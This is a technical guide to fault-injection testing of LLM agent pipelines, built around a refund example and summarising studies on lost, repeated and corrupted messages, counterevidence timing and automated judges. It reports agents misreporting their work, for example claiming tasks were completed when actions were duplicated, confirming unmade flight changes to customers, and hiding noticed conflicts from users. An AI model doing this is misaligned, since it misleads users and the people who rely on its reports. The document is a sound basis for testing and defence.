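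In the MCP-Injector study, no fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs with scheduled faults (12.2%). In 29 of them the agent made no tool call, and in the other 26 the injector chose an intermittent fault that never fired. Compared with the clean runs, the average task score was 60% lower across all 450 runs and 67% lower across only the runs that a fault reached.

The 60% measures what happens when the tester switches the injector on, including runs without a fault, which dilute the fault's effect. The 67% is closer to the effect of a fault that arrives, but it can be biased in either direction because the agent's own behaviour determines which runs it includes.

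Suppose that in 10 of every 100 runs, the worker gives up before sending message 4 and the refund fails. Of the other 90 refunds, 80 succeed, so the clean success rate is 80%. The shop now injects a harmless fault into message 4. If it excludes the 10 runs that the fault never reached, the faulted success rate becomes 80 out of 90, or 89%, and the fault appears to help. If the runs that the fault never reaches are instead the easy ones, such as when an agent answers correctly from memory and never calls the tool, excluding them makes the fault look more harmful than it is.

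The tester can avoid this bias by selecting the clean runs in the same way. The do-nothing operator can record which clean runs reached the injection point, and the tester can then compare only those runs to the faulted runs that reached it. In the example, both rates are then 80 out of 90. If the faults are random, the injector can also draw a fault schedule during the clean runs and log where the first fault would have struck, since clean and faulted runs are treated the same until that point.

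A rough check for selection bias is to divide the average drop over all runs by the share of runs that a fault reached. Iannillo and colleagues measured an average drop of 4.85 points out of 10 over all runs, and faults reached 87.8% of them. If the faults had no effect on the other runs, the drop in the runs they reached should be about 5.5 points. The measured drop in those runs was 5.4, so selection bias was probably small.

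The fault-injection runs that received no fault are a poor control group. They scored 6.93 on average, against 7.61 for the clean runs of the same tasks. Iannillo and colleagues warn that these runs are "not a randomized control".

The same caution applies to comparing runs by how many faults they met. In that study, runs with more faults scored no lower and, if anything, slightly higher. Most of the damage came with the first fault, and agents that kept calling tools met more faults while still producing partial answers. To find out whether three faults are worse than one, the tester has to assign the number of faults at random before the run starts.

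### Reporting checklist

A report on a fault-injection test should give:

- the number of different tasks, the number of runs per task in each arm, and whether clean and faulted runs alternated;
- the model version, temperature and other settings, with the dates of the runs;
- the smallest effect that the test was designed to detect, with its significance level and power;
- the success rate in each arm, and the difference with a confidence interval that treats the task as the unit;
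- the number of tasks that went from success to failure and the number that went the other way;
- for any clean-conditional loss or robustness score, the value that a second set of clean runs produces;
- the number of faults scheduled and applied, and the average number per run for each agent;
- the result for all scheduled runs and, separately, for runs that a fault reached, compared with clean runs selected in the same way;
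- the number of crashes, timeouts and excluded runs in each arm, and whether they counted as failures.

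## Testing lost, late and repeated messages

The refund pipeline may recover from losing message 3 but not message 4, even though the fault is the same. The worker can look up a missing order record again, but if its evidence is lost on the way to the verifier, the worker may already have finished, and nothing requests the evidence again. To measure how much the location matters, a tester applies the same kind of fault to different messages, one at a time, and compares the results on the same tasks.

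### Three places and three workflows

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues did this on 100 tasks from five domains. Three are simulated websites from the WebArena benchmark (a shop, the shop's administration pages and a discussion forum). The other two are software repairs from SWE-bench and office work from TheAgentCompany. They ran each task with three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B).

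The three injection points are the message types introduced earlier: action requests, observations and evidence handoffs.

Zhou and colleagues built three workflows in AutoGen, a framework for multi-agent applications:

- The *sequential* workflow is a single line of planner, worker, verifier and decision agent, much like the refund pipeline.
- The *flat* workflow has the same line, plus a second branch that takes the worker's evidence straight to the decision agent.
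- In the *hierarchical* workflow, one supervisor gives the worker its task, receives the evidence, and does the verifying and deciding itself.

The main set of runs had seven conditions. One had no fault, one dropped the action request, and five disturbed the evidence handoff: loss, a missed deadline, replay of an old message, partial content and altered meaning. With three repetitions throughout, there were 18,900 runs. Of the 16,200 scheduled faults, 15,882 reached their target, and 80.2% of those runs failed. In another 5,400 runs, the observation was lost or its meaning was altered, so that the effects of loss could be compared across the evidence handoff, the action request and the observation.

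### An observation can come back

To compare the places where they injected losses, Zhou and colleagues kept only cases in which the clean run had succeeded and the loss had reached its target at every place. The administration tasks gave the clearest result.

| Model | Workflow | Success after losing the request | After losing the observation | After losing the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
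| | Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| | Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Sequential | 72.4% | 75.9% | 0% |
| | Hierarchical | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0% |
| | Flat | 75.0% | 78.6% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Sequential | 56.2% | 35.4% | 0% |
| | Hierarchical | 55.1% | 34.7% | 0% |
| | Flat | 55.1% | 34.7% | 100% |

The sequential and hierarchical workflows had success rates between 34.7% and 75.9% when they lost an observation, and 0% when they lost the final evidence.

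The difference comes from when in the run the message is lost. In these tasks the worker repeatedly calls a tool, reads the page it returns and chooses the next call. Zhou and colleagues examined the records of 110 DeepSeek runs of the sequential and hierarchical workflows in which an observation had gone missing. In 82 of them, the worker received another table from the website in a later message, and 74 of those runs succeeded. In the other 28, no further table arrived, and all of them failed. In the 110 matched runs where the evidence went missing instead, the worker had already finished this loop and made no more tool calls.

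This comparison was made after the fact, and the agents' own behaviour determined which runs received another table. A run that was going badly for some other reason might also have stopped early. Still, 28 failures out of 28 are hard to explain if the missing table played no part. Recovery also required later observations to get through, so a second tool call would not have helped in a test that dropped every observation.

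Losing an early message can do more harm than losing a late one. On the forum, software and office tasks, no matched run in any workflow succeeded after losing the request or the observation. Zhou and colleagues found no later step in those runs that fetched the information again. In flat workflows, losing the evidence did less harm on these tasks. Depending on the model, success ranged from 92.7% to 100% on the forum, from 78.9% to 100% on software repairs and from 42.9% to 100% on office work. A tester therefore can't rank a pipeline's messages by how early or late they come.

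Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Sherlock*, a study of which steps in a workflow most deserve an expensive check. They injected faults one step at a time into more than 100 workflows by changing a step's instructions, removing context from earlier steps or replacing its output. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first step, and faults in the middle did the least. Ro and colleagues explain that later steps can often correct a mistake made in the middle, while nothing comes after the last step. However, part of the damage from faults in the last step is automatic, because replacing that step's output replaces the answer being graded.

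### Varying what later steps can see

Zhou and colleagues inferred from their records that recovery depends on whether the lost information can still be obtained. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) directly varied whether the information could be obtained, though their fault was a wrong value rather than a lost message.

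Bu and colleagues split arithmetic word problems among four agents in a row. Each later agent normally saw only the previous agent's output. The first agent's output always contained a wrong intermediate step and a wrong answer. The researchers showed the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later agents, and changed nothing else.

With the model Phi-4, the faulted pipeline solved 23 of 120 problems when no later agent saw the original problem and 70 when all three did. Without the fault, it solved 100 and 99 respectively, so seeing the original problem helped only in recovering from the fault. Bu and colleagues also replaced every word of the problem with a blank to check that the extra text was not responsible for the improvement, and the faulted pipeline solved 22.

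The results for the other models were less clear. Qwen3-14B went from 25 to 72 correct answers under the fault, but also from 68 to 104 without it. Most of its gain came from fixing a pipeline that gave its agents too little information even without the fault, and the part specific to the fault was too small to distinguish from zero. A tester who gives later agents another source of information should therefore repeat the clean runs too, since their success rate may also rise.

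### How much of the flat workflow's lead comes from its design

Across all the applied faults in the main experiment, the flat workflow completed 53.0% of its runs, the sequential one 3.3% and the hierarchical one 3.2%. Almost all of the gap comes from one injection point, so it isn't a strong argument for flat workflows.

The flat workflow's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential workflow's when the evidence handoff failed to arrive, and 42.3 points higher when the handoff arrived with altered meaning. The two workflows differed by less than one point when the fault was in the request or the observation. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the second branch helps only if it still carries the evidence.

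When the fault struck the handoff, the branch always carried intact evidence, because its copy was made before the injection point. The test thus measured whether the decision agent would use that copy. It usually did, which is useful to know, but the result is little evidence about faults that affect both copies. If the worker itself writes 2,500 instead of 250, for example, both branches carry 2,500. In a smaller follow-up, Zhou and colleagues corrupted every evidence path, and the flat workflow went from 18 successes in 18 runs to none.

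The mix of faults also favoured the flat workflow, because five of the six fault conditions disturbed the handoff. The paired comparison of workflows spread its five conditions more evenly, with one at the request, two at the observation and two at the handoff. The flat workflow's average lead over the sequential one across those five is about 22 points, compared with 50 in the headline figures. A shop whose messages are mostly lost between the worker and the order database would gain almost nothing from the second branch.

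A direct branch may also let the pipeline skip verification. In the sequential workflow, the decision agent gets information about the evidence only from the verifier. If the refund pipeline had a direct branch and message 4 were lost, the decision agent could pay the customer based on evidence that no verifier had checked, and a benchmark would record this as a success.

A workflow's name does not reliably predict how other systems with that name will behave. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put mistakes into the messages of one agent, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat systems and 23.7% in linear ones. In their hierarchical systems, a senior agent received several versions of the answer from agents working on the same subtask, whereas the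 supervisor in the newer experiment received one version from one worker. The two studies rank the designs differently, but in both, the deciding agent in the most robust design had another source to consult.

Changing the model made much less difference than changing the paths. On 1,408 faulted cases shared by all the models and workflows, switching to another model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat workflow rescued 19.3% to 27.0%.

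### When a correct answer counts as a failure

The zeros in the table also depend on what counts as success. For workflows that rely on evidence, Zhou and colleagues' test may require the expected evidence to reach the decision, as well as a correct answer. In one forum run, the final answer matched the expected text, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence behind the answer was incomplete.

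Under such a rule, a sequential workflow that loses its evidence handoff fails even if its answer is correct. Some of the failures may therefore be correct answers without supporting evidence, and the published success rates do not separate these from wrong answers. This most affects the comparison between lost observations and lost evidence handoffs, because a workflow still has time to assemble the required evidence after losing an observation, but not after losing the handoff.

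The rule is sensible for refunds, because a decision agent that pays 250 dollars without having seen the order record has been lucky, and the shop would not want to rely on luck. But a single pass or fail result would treat a pipeline that stops and alerts an employee the same as one that pays the wrong sum, which is much worse. For each run, the shop should record the amount paid, whether the decision agent had the evidence for it, and whether the pipeline stopped or asked for help.

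### Repeated and misdirected messages

Loss did severe damage in these experiments, but Jia and colleagues found that communication faults did the least damage of all the types they tested. They injected three communication faults into MetaGPT, the system of software-writing agents: the message storm and message cycle described earlier, and "broadcast amplification", which sends a message to agents that have no use for it. With each fault, MetaGPT still completed more than 93% of the tasks it had solved without a fault.

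MetaGPT's program code removes duplicate messages and detects cycles, and each agent subscribes only to messages from relevant other agents. These filters resolved every injected fault, so the agents themselves had little to do. The faults may not have caused the few failures on tasks that MetaGPT no longer solved. With DeepSeek-V3, it solved 89.0% of its tasks in clean runs, so up to about 11% of the originally solved tasks could fail on a repeat by chance alone.

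The two findings are compatible because repetition adds messages and loss removes them. If the verifier receives message 4 five times, a filter can discard four copies and leave it with the evidence, but no filter can supply a message that never arrived. Misdirection is harmless in the same way if the intended recipient also gets its copy. Otherwise the fault includes a loss, though MetaGPT's shared message pool might still supply the missing message. Jia and colleagues injected these faults only into MetaGPT, because the other two systems had no communication module to manipulate, so the result describes one well-defended system.

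MetaGPT's task was also forgiving, since reading an instruction twice does not change anything outside the pipeline. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested actions that can do harm when repeated, such as paying a customer, in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. In one condition, the network delivered a request twice and the service carried it out twice, while the agent saw an ordinary success message. The six strongest models ended up with a duplicate action in 74% of these episodes.

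The choice of model hardly affected the duplicate rate, which was 74% or 75% for eight of the nine models, because the agent received no sign that anything was wrong. Whether the service could recognise a repeated request by its identifying number mattered much more. Only some services in the original sandbox could do this. When Li let every service do it, the duplicate rate for the four models tested fell from 74% to 7%. This is the same kind of defence as MetaGPT's filter, and the results with and without it show how much the filter contributed.

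A late message can lead to a repeated one. In another of Li's conditions, a request timed out while still in transit. The agent typically checked whether the action had happened, found nothing, and sent the request again. The original request took effect 90 simulated seconds after it was sent. The strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of these episodes, even though checking before retrying is normally careful practice. To reproduce this failure, the injector has to deliver the late message after the agent has retried, rather than discard it.

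Li also found that agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, which is another reason to count payments in the service's own record.

### Predicting where a loss is fatal

With six messages, the refund pipeline has 63 possible combinations of losses, and a larger pipeline has far too many to test. Engineers of distributed systems can choose among them using a method called lineage-driven fault injection. It works backwards from a correct outcome, identifying at each step what made the outcome possible and what could have taken its place. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) adapted the method for Netflix in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*. They report that the original research version had found bugs with orders of magnitude fewer runs than random injection.

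The idea behind it is that a system tolerates a fault only if it has another way to reach the same result. That fits the experiments above well, and a tester can apply it to an agent pipeline by hand:

1. Record several successful clean runs. For each message, note which later steps use its content. One run is not enough, because agents may take different routes to the same refund.
2. Work backwards from the correct payment. For each message, list any other source of the same information that a later step could still reach after the loss. A copy counts only if the fault cannot affect it too.
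3. Write down a prediction for each message before injecting anything.
4. Drop each message once, on the same tasks, with clean runs for comparison. About 40 runs per message are enough to detect a fall in success from 80% to 50%.
5. Compare the results with the predictions, and read the records of the runs that disagree.

Suppose the shop's worker stops after sending message 4, the verifier can't query the order database, and the planner doesn't wait for a result. The predictions would then be as follows.

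| Lost message | Who needs it | Other source after the loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruction | Worker | None | Fatal |
| 2. Lookup call | Order database | The worker can call again | Survivable |
| 3. Order record | Worker | The worker can call again | Survivable |
| 4. Evidence | Verifier | None | Fatal |
| 5. Approval | Decision agent | None | Fatal |
| 6. Payment call | Payment service | The decision agent can call again | Survivable if the agent notices that no confirmation came |

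The injections are still necessary because a record of a successful run shows which messages the agents used, but not what they would have done without them. Alvaro and colleagues had the same problem at Netflix, where the records showed which services had handled a request but not which backups could have replaced them. Agents add another uncertainty, because a worker that can repeat a lookup may not do so.

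The most useful disagreement is a failure after a loss that the pipeline should have survived. If refunds fail whenever message 3 disappears, the worker is not making the second call that the design relies on, and the shop has a fault to repair. It is also worth investigating when the pipeline should have failed but pays the right amount, for example after losing message 4. The tester may have overlooked another source, such as a price in the planner's instruction, or the verifier may have approved a refund without any evidence.

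Each fault should be triggered by an event, such as the worker sending its evidence, rather than by a timer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a fault on a timer tests whatever the system happens to be doing at that moment. In an agent pipeline, the ten-second mark could come before the lookup in one run and after the handoff in the next.

The tester should also check that the fault doesn't disable the measurement. Some of the faults injected at Netflix stopped customers' devices from reporting errors, so Alvaro and colleagues treated missing reports as failures until someone had investigated them.

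Removing one message at a time doesn't test the backups. Where the table lists another source for a message, the tester should next remove both at once, for example the order record and the reply to the repeat lookup. In a pipeline with a direct branch like the flat workflow's, the tester should also remove the evidence together with its direct copy. If the refund still goes through, the list of sources is incomplete. If it fails, the tester should check whether the pipeline stops safely or pays the customer anyway.

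## Testing corrupted messages that look normal

Plausible faults, such as an amount of 2,500 dollars in message 4, take more work to test than lost messages do. The tester has to make one fact false without changing anything else, then determine whether an agent accepted it and whether that agent had enough information to detect the error.

### Making one fact false

Five kinds of plausible fault cover most of what researchers have tried.

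| Fault | Example in the refund pipeline | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Message 4 arrives without the return status | The message still parses, and no other part of it gives the return status |
| Old value | The worker receives last week's record of order 1182 | The old record differs from the current one in something that affects the refund |
| Swapped identifier | A lookup of order 1182 returns order 1183 | Order 1183 exists and would lead to a different refund |
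| Rewritten fact | A second model changes "undamaged" to "damaged" in the worker's summary | The new claim is there, the old one is gone, and the rest is the same |
| False success | The payment service reports a payment that it did not make | The service's own record is the same before and after the call |

For structured messages, a program can compare the original and altered versions field by field and reject any fault that changes more than the tester planned. However, this comparison does not show whether the changed fact matters.

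Removing a field creates a plausible fault only if the task needs the field but the message format doesn't require it. If the format requires the field, the runtime rejects the message, and the tester has injected a malformed message instead. Zhou and colleagues describe a forum run in which the message to the verifier lost three fields of evidence and still parsed.

Old values often come with a date, and the tester has to decide whether to leave it in. In one AgentCheck scenario by Mazumder and Lia, the user asks for the current population of India. The injector replaces the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion and leaves the census year in the altered reply. Three of five agent configurations still presented the census figure as current. Removing the year would change what the scenario tests, because nothing in the altered reply would show that the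 figure was old.

Swapping only an identifier can make a message contradict itself. If the injector changes the order number but leaves the customer's name from the original order, an agent may notice the mismatch. Swapping the whole record avoids this, as in the earlier example of a database that returns the wrong order. The two orders also need different prices, because otherwise the pipeline pays the right amount by luck and appears to have caught the fault.

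Using a second model to rewrite messages carries the greatest risk of unintended changes. Jia and colleagues used GPT-5-mini for this and reran the roughly 1% of injections that failed. Some failed because the model's output did not pass the injector's structural checks, but passing those checks does not show that the model changed only one fact.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) controlled the content more tightly. For web searches, they chose a false answer to each question in advance and confirmed that it was not another form of the true one. GPT-5.6-Luna then worked the false answer into the search results, and a program checked that the edited results contained the false answer and no known form of the true one, even in the web addresses. For document summaries, they allowed one edit per summary. The edit had to keep at least 85% of the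 original's content words if it replaced a claim, and at least 92% if it added one. The researchers also read all 90 altered summaries.

To create a false success, the injector has to let the tool validate the request as usual, block the change to the tool's state and still return the normal confirmation. It also needs a rule for repeated requests. If the decision agent sends the payment call again and the second call goes through, the report of success becomes true, and the rest of the run no longer tests the fault.

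Finally, the tester should record how believable the false value is, because this strongly affects the result. In the search tests by Yang and colleagues, agents put the false answer in their final reply in 68.0% of runs when it had once been true or was easy to confuse with the truth. The rate was 36.9% when the false answer was an invented name or an absurd number, and 12.6% when it was the answer to an unrelated question.

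### How often nothing signals the problem

Zhou and colleagues classed 1,722 of 8,335 failures (20.7%) as silent, meaning that nothing signalled a problem when the fault took effect. This share varied widely between faults.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence with missing content | 76.2% |
| Evidence with altered meaning | 26.3% |
| Old evidence replayed | 10.0% |
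| Lost action request | 2.3% |
| Lost final evidence | 0% |
| Final evidence past its deadline | 0% |

Missing content accounted for 69.6% of the silent failures. The overall figure of 20.7% therefore depends on how often the experimenters injected each fault, and more partial messages would have raised it.

The percentages also leave out roughly a third of the about 12,700 failed runs with an applied fault, because their records did not show how the pipeline had handled the fault. The rate for missing content partly reflects the previous section's scoring rule, under which a correct answer without its evidence can count as a failure. The zeros for lost and late evidence depend on this experiment's runtime, which detected that an expected message had not arrived. If a runtime instead called the verifier with a blank in place of the evidence, the same loss could become a silent failure.

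Whether altered meaning or missing content does more damage depends on the task. In the flat workflow, altered meaning made 99.6% of the shopping runs fail but only 3.1% of the software repairs. Missing content made 53.0% of the shopping runs and 100% of the software repairs fail. Zhou and colleagues explain that the software workflow needs explicit evidence for its final decision. In the shopping tasks, the agent may already have completed its action on the website when the fault changes the evidence for it. A team therefore can't assume that the worst fault in another pipeline is also the worst in its own.

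A second path for the evidence barely reduced silent failures. In matched runs with complete records, 94.6% failed in the sequential workflow and 32.1% in the flat one, but silent failures occurred in 17.6% of the sequential runs and 16.6% of the flat ones. Silent failures therefore made up about a fifth of all failures in the sequential workflow and just over half in the flat one.

### Visible errors and bad data

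Three other studies compare explicit errors with faults that look normal. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* summarises tests of five agent systems in which the injector altered the underlying model's responses. The systems detected server errors and timeouts and retried. They accepted empty responses, and responses cut off at 30% of their length, because these looked like valid output. Truncation reduced the share of solved tasks more than any other fault, yet diagnosis identified it correctly only 4.3% of the time. Across all faults, a rule-based diagnosis method was right in about 52% of cases and a language model in about 47%.

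The summary gives only average drops, not the drop for each fault. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, faults lowered the score of MapCoder, a linear pipeline, by an average of 48.6 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Three other multi-agent systems lost between 18.5 and 24.2 points. MapCoder ranked last on HumanEval with all four models tested, but the order of the other systems varied. EvoMAC, for instance, lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with each of the other three models. The HumanEval figures therefore don't support the conclusion in AgentChaos that the ranking of the systems is identical for all four models.

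AgentCheck allows a more direct comparison. Mazumder and Lia tested each agent configuration on 40 scenarios with tool errors (timeouts, server errors, refused permissions and changed field names) and 40 with bad data (out of date, contradictory, off-topic or empty). To pass, the agent had to report the problem rather than make up a value or treat the data as reliable.

| Agent configuration | Tool errors handled (of 40) | Bad data handled (of 40) |
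|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain tool calls | 40 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning before each call | 40 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 |

The agents handled 184 of 200 tool errors and 95 of 200 cases of bad data. Mazumder and Lia adapted most of the tool errors from an existing benchmark but wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves, so part of the gap may come from differences in difficulty, not just in how visible the faults were. Still, every configuration did worse on bad data, including the two that handled every tool error.

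In MAS-FIRE, Jia and colleagues used their rewriting model to insert false facts, unjustified certainty or made-up reasoning into MetaGPT's messages. The robustness score was 45.3% with GPT-5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3, compared with more than 93% for the duplicated and misdirected messages in the previous section. Chance variation could account for only about 1 point of GPT-5's loss and 11 of DeepSeek-V3's. Jia and colleagues attribute GPT-5's higher score to its tendency to compare incoming information with the original task, which remains available in MetaGPT's shared message pool.

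They also report that MetaGPT's built-in mechanisms responded to the false fact in 42.2% of tasks with GPT-5 and 5.5% with DeepSeek-V3, while the models' reasoning responded in 100%. The 100% figure is hard to read as a detection rate, because their list of responses to this fault includes fully accepting the false information.

Agents sometimes notice a problem in a tool's result but don't tell the user. Yang and colleagues corrupted the results of three tools and tested 14 models. When the errors were plausible, agents passed on the false content in 68.0% of web searches, 40.1% of summaries from another agent and 35.5% of calculations by a code tool. Among the search and calculation runs that passed on false content, only 4.2% of final answers contained a warning. Yet two Qwen models that print their full reasoning mentioned a conflict there in 88% and 96% of the calculation runs in which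 they gave the false result. In many of these cases, the reasoning also included the correct number.

How false information reaches an agent can matter as much as its content. Six models adopted a corrupted calculation in 40.2% of runs when it came from the code tool, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The agent's access to the tool also differed between the two conditions, so the route may not explain the whole difference. A tester should still inject the fault where it would occur in use, instead of pasting it into the prompt.

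### When believing a false message is the agent's fault

Suppose a bug in the order database gives the worker a price of 2,500 dollars for order 1182. Message 4 and its supporting record then both contain the wrong amount, and the verifier approves it. This test shows that the error spreads, but not that the verifier ignores evidence, because the verifier may never have received any evidence that the amount was wrong.

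*SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) argues that many fault-injection results blur these two claims. Its argument is that an agent, unlike the programs engineers traditionally test, chooses its own next steps and so partly decides which evidence it will see. Two runs with the same fault and the same wrong outcome can therefore differ in what the agent had seen when it went wrong. To say that an agent relied on a false statement despite *counterevidence*, the tester has to show that sufficient counterevidence was visible before the agent first used the statement.

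For an observation to count as counterevidence, it has to meet five conditions:

- Authority: its source is at least as authoritative on the fact as the false message. The record of the customer's original payment qualifies, but another agent's guess does not.
- Entity: it concerns the same thing, here order 1182.
- Scope: it concerns the same state of that thing. A price from before a discount does not refute the price after it.
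- Independence: the fault has not altered it. A second lookup in the faulty database would return 2,500 again and prove nothing.
- Sufficiency: it contradicts the false statement, given what the agent already knows about the task and its tools.

The timing test compares two moments in a run. Let T<sub>E</sub> be the step at which the agent has received all the counterevidence it needs, and T<sub>S</sub> the first step after the fault at which the agent uses the affected fact, correctly or not. Counterevidence was timely if

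T<sub>E</sub> < T<sub>S</sub>.

If no counterevidence appears, T<sub>E</sub> is infinite. Looking up a fact to check it does not count as using it, but approving an amount does. According to He and colleagues, a run *adopts* the fault if the agent treats the false statement, or something derived from it, as true in a message or action.

Suppose the verifier in the example can look up the customer's original payment, which still shows 250 dollars. Four runs with the same fault might then go as follows.

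| What the verifier does | Counterevidence | What the run shows |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the payment, sees 250, approves 2,500 | Before first use | It relied on the false amount despite the evidence |
| Approves 2,500, then looks up the payment | After first use | It acted before checking |
| Approves 2,500 and never looks up the payment | Never | It did not check, and the error spread |
| Looks up the payment, sees 250, rejects 2,500 | Before first use | It used the evidence |

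If the injector changes only the amount in message 4 and leaves 250 in the supporting record, the verifier receives the fault together with the evidence against it. Every run then passes the timing test, as long as the verifier has the rule that a refund should match the price paid.

The third run is arguably the verifier's fault too, because it was about to approve a large payment and didn't use an available lookup. He and colleagues don't deny this. They include a fault in their benchmark only if they can demonstrate a permitted series of steps that reveals the counterevidence in time, so the agent always has an opportunity to check. But failing to look for evidence is a different weakness from disregarding it, and the shop can't tell which one its verifier has from a test that reports only the share of wrong payments.

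Yang and colleagues use another standard, the *override rate*, which is how often an agent adopts a false result on questions that it answers correctly without the tool. It was 56.4% for searches, 26.8% for summaries and 33.5% for calculations. The definition used by He and colleagues doesn't count a model's own knowledge as counterevidence, because the agent has to receive the evidence during the task. The override rate suits arithmetic and general knowledge, but not facts that a model has to look up, such as the price of order 1182.

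A tester may also want to know whether a faulty source is worse than none. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents that receive misleading feedback with matched agents that receive no task evidence, and finds that persistent misleading feedback can leave agents worse off than having no evidence. For the shop, the tester would compare a verifier that uses a faulty order database with one that has no access to the database. If the verifier without access makes fewer wrong payments, the pipeline would do better to ignore the database when its data looks suspect.

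### Reports of updates that never happened

SSCBench uses two environments from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline. He and colleagues built 30 cases for each of four faults, 120 in total:

- A flight reservation shows a return date that is too early to fit the outbound flight.
- A reservation shows the wrong type of payment.
- An order shows the wrong version of a product.
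- The airline's system confirms a change to a reservation but does not make it.

They tested five agent configurations: two DeepSeek models, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. For each configuration, they injected faults only in cases it had already solved without one. This came to 1,191 faulted runs, including three repetitions for three of the configurations. The main results use only the first repetition.

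Agents may not compare a wrong value with the evidence against it, even when both are in the same record. The record with the wrong return date also contained evidence against that date, but the agents adopted the date in all 149 runs. The record with the wrong payment type also contained an identifier that revealed the right one, but agents adopted the wrong type in 89 of 150 runs.

The agent could discover the unmade update only by reading the reservation again. It adopted the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs, typically by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. In only 17 of these 101 runs, the agent had seen the unchanged reservation before it first relied on the confirmation. It saw the reservation afterwards in 27 runs and never saw it in 57.

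Counterevidence was timely in 57 of the 141 runs, and the agent adopted the fault in 17 of those (30%). It adopted the fault in all 84 other runs. This fits the idea that agents mostly use evidence once they have it, though He and colleagues caution that such comparisons are descriptive. An agent that checks early may be more careful in other ways too. The 17 runs are also limited evidence about agents in general, because at least 13 came from one configuration, DeepSeek Flash.

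Models with identical adoption rates could still behave differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both adopted the false confirmation every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro never reread the reservation in its 30 runs. GPT-5.6 Terra reread it in 22 of 25, but in 20 of those only after relying on the confirmation. A shop would want to know which model its decision agent resembles, because an agent that checks too late needs its steps reordered, while one that never checks needs an added step.

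In a follow-up with four of the configurations, He and colleagues kept the models and faults the same but removed an interface cue that prompted agents to read the reservation again. The number of runs with timely counterevidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and adoption rose from 76 of 115 to all 115. An adoption rate therefore depends on the agent's tools and instructions as well as the agent itself, and a tester who makes minor edits to a tool's wording between two tests may unintentionally change the result.

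The timing can also vary when the same case is run again with the same configuration. Three configurations had repeated runs, and in 11 of the 89 groups of repeated runs, the timing fell into more than one category. The tester therefore has to determine the timing for each run and can't infer it from the case.

In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent saw the evidence late, it no longer endorsed the false confirmation at the end. In 14 of the 17 runs with timely evidence, the agent still endorsed it. A test that checked only the agent's final position would count the late runs as recoveries. But a change of mind does not undo the agent's earlier actions, and in the refund pipeline the money may already have left the account.

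### What an oracle has to establish

An oracle is the procedure that decides whether a run behaved correctly. For a lost message, it can often just check the payment record. When a corrupted message looks normal, that record is still the best evidence of the outcome, but it doesn't show what happened during the run. In a follow-up by Zhou and colleagues, the flat workflow completed every task with an injected fault, although in 97.2% of the runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence at some point.

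To judge the agents as well as the outcome, the shop's oracle has to answer four questions about each run:

1. Did the false statement reach the agent?
2. Did the agent rely on it, or only mention it? A verifier that writes "2,500 looks too high" has not adopted the amount.
3. At which step did the agent first use the fact?
4. Had sufficient counterevidence arrived by then?

Testers can answer the first question from the injector's log. A distinctive wrong amount, such as 2,517 dollars, helps with the second and third, because a program can search later messages for it. The search will miss derived values, such as 2,467 if the worker subtracts a 50-dollar voucher. To answer the fourth question, testers must write down before the test what would count as counterevidence for each fault. The oracle should also be able to return "undecidable", so that an ambiguous message is not counted as a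 pass or a failure by default.

People can answer these questions consistently. Three reviewers independently labelled 120 SSCBench runs and agreed almost perfectly on adoption, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people) of 0.97. In 86 runs, all three identified a step that first relied on the false fact, and they chose the same step in 84 of them. The labels for He and colleagues' main results came from automatic rules written for each fault, which matched the reviewers' final decision on adoption in 111 of the 120 runs.

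General-purpose automated judges did much worse. The table gives each judge's F1 score for detecting adoption, which combines the share of adoptions it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect judge scores 1. The table also gives the share of runs with adoption in which the judge located the exact step where the agent first relied on the fault. False alarms are faulted runs in which the judge reported adoption but the agent had not adopted the fault.

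| Judge | F1 for adoption | Exact first step | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks message formats | 0 | 0% | 0 of 32 |
| Language model with the record of the run | 0.64 | 34% | 15 of 22 |
| Language model that also knows the fault and its counterevidence | 0.82 | 49% | 16 of 20 |
| AgentRx, a failure-diagnosis tool, with the same knowledge | 0.82 | 51% | 16 of 30 |
| Rules derived from clean data | 0.77 | 0% | 29 of 32 |

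The format checker found nothing, as expected, because these faults keep the format intact. Telling the language model about the fault improved both of its scores, but it still found where the agent first relied on the corrupted message in only about half the runs. The false alarms suggest that these judges mostly detect that something is wrong in a run, whether or not the agent relied on the corrupted message. A tester using them would blame many agents that had resisted the fault.

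Their errors also depend on the quantity the test is meant to measure. AgentRx found 93% of adoptions when counterevidence had arrived before first use and 90% when it arrived later, but only 9% when it never arrived, because a record without a contradiction gave it little evidence of an adoption. Counterevidence never arrived in more than half of the adoptions of the unmade update, so AgentRx would probably have missed most of them.

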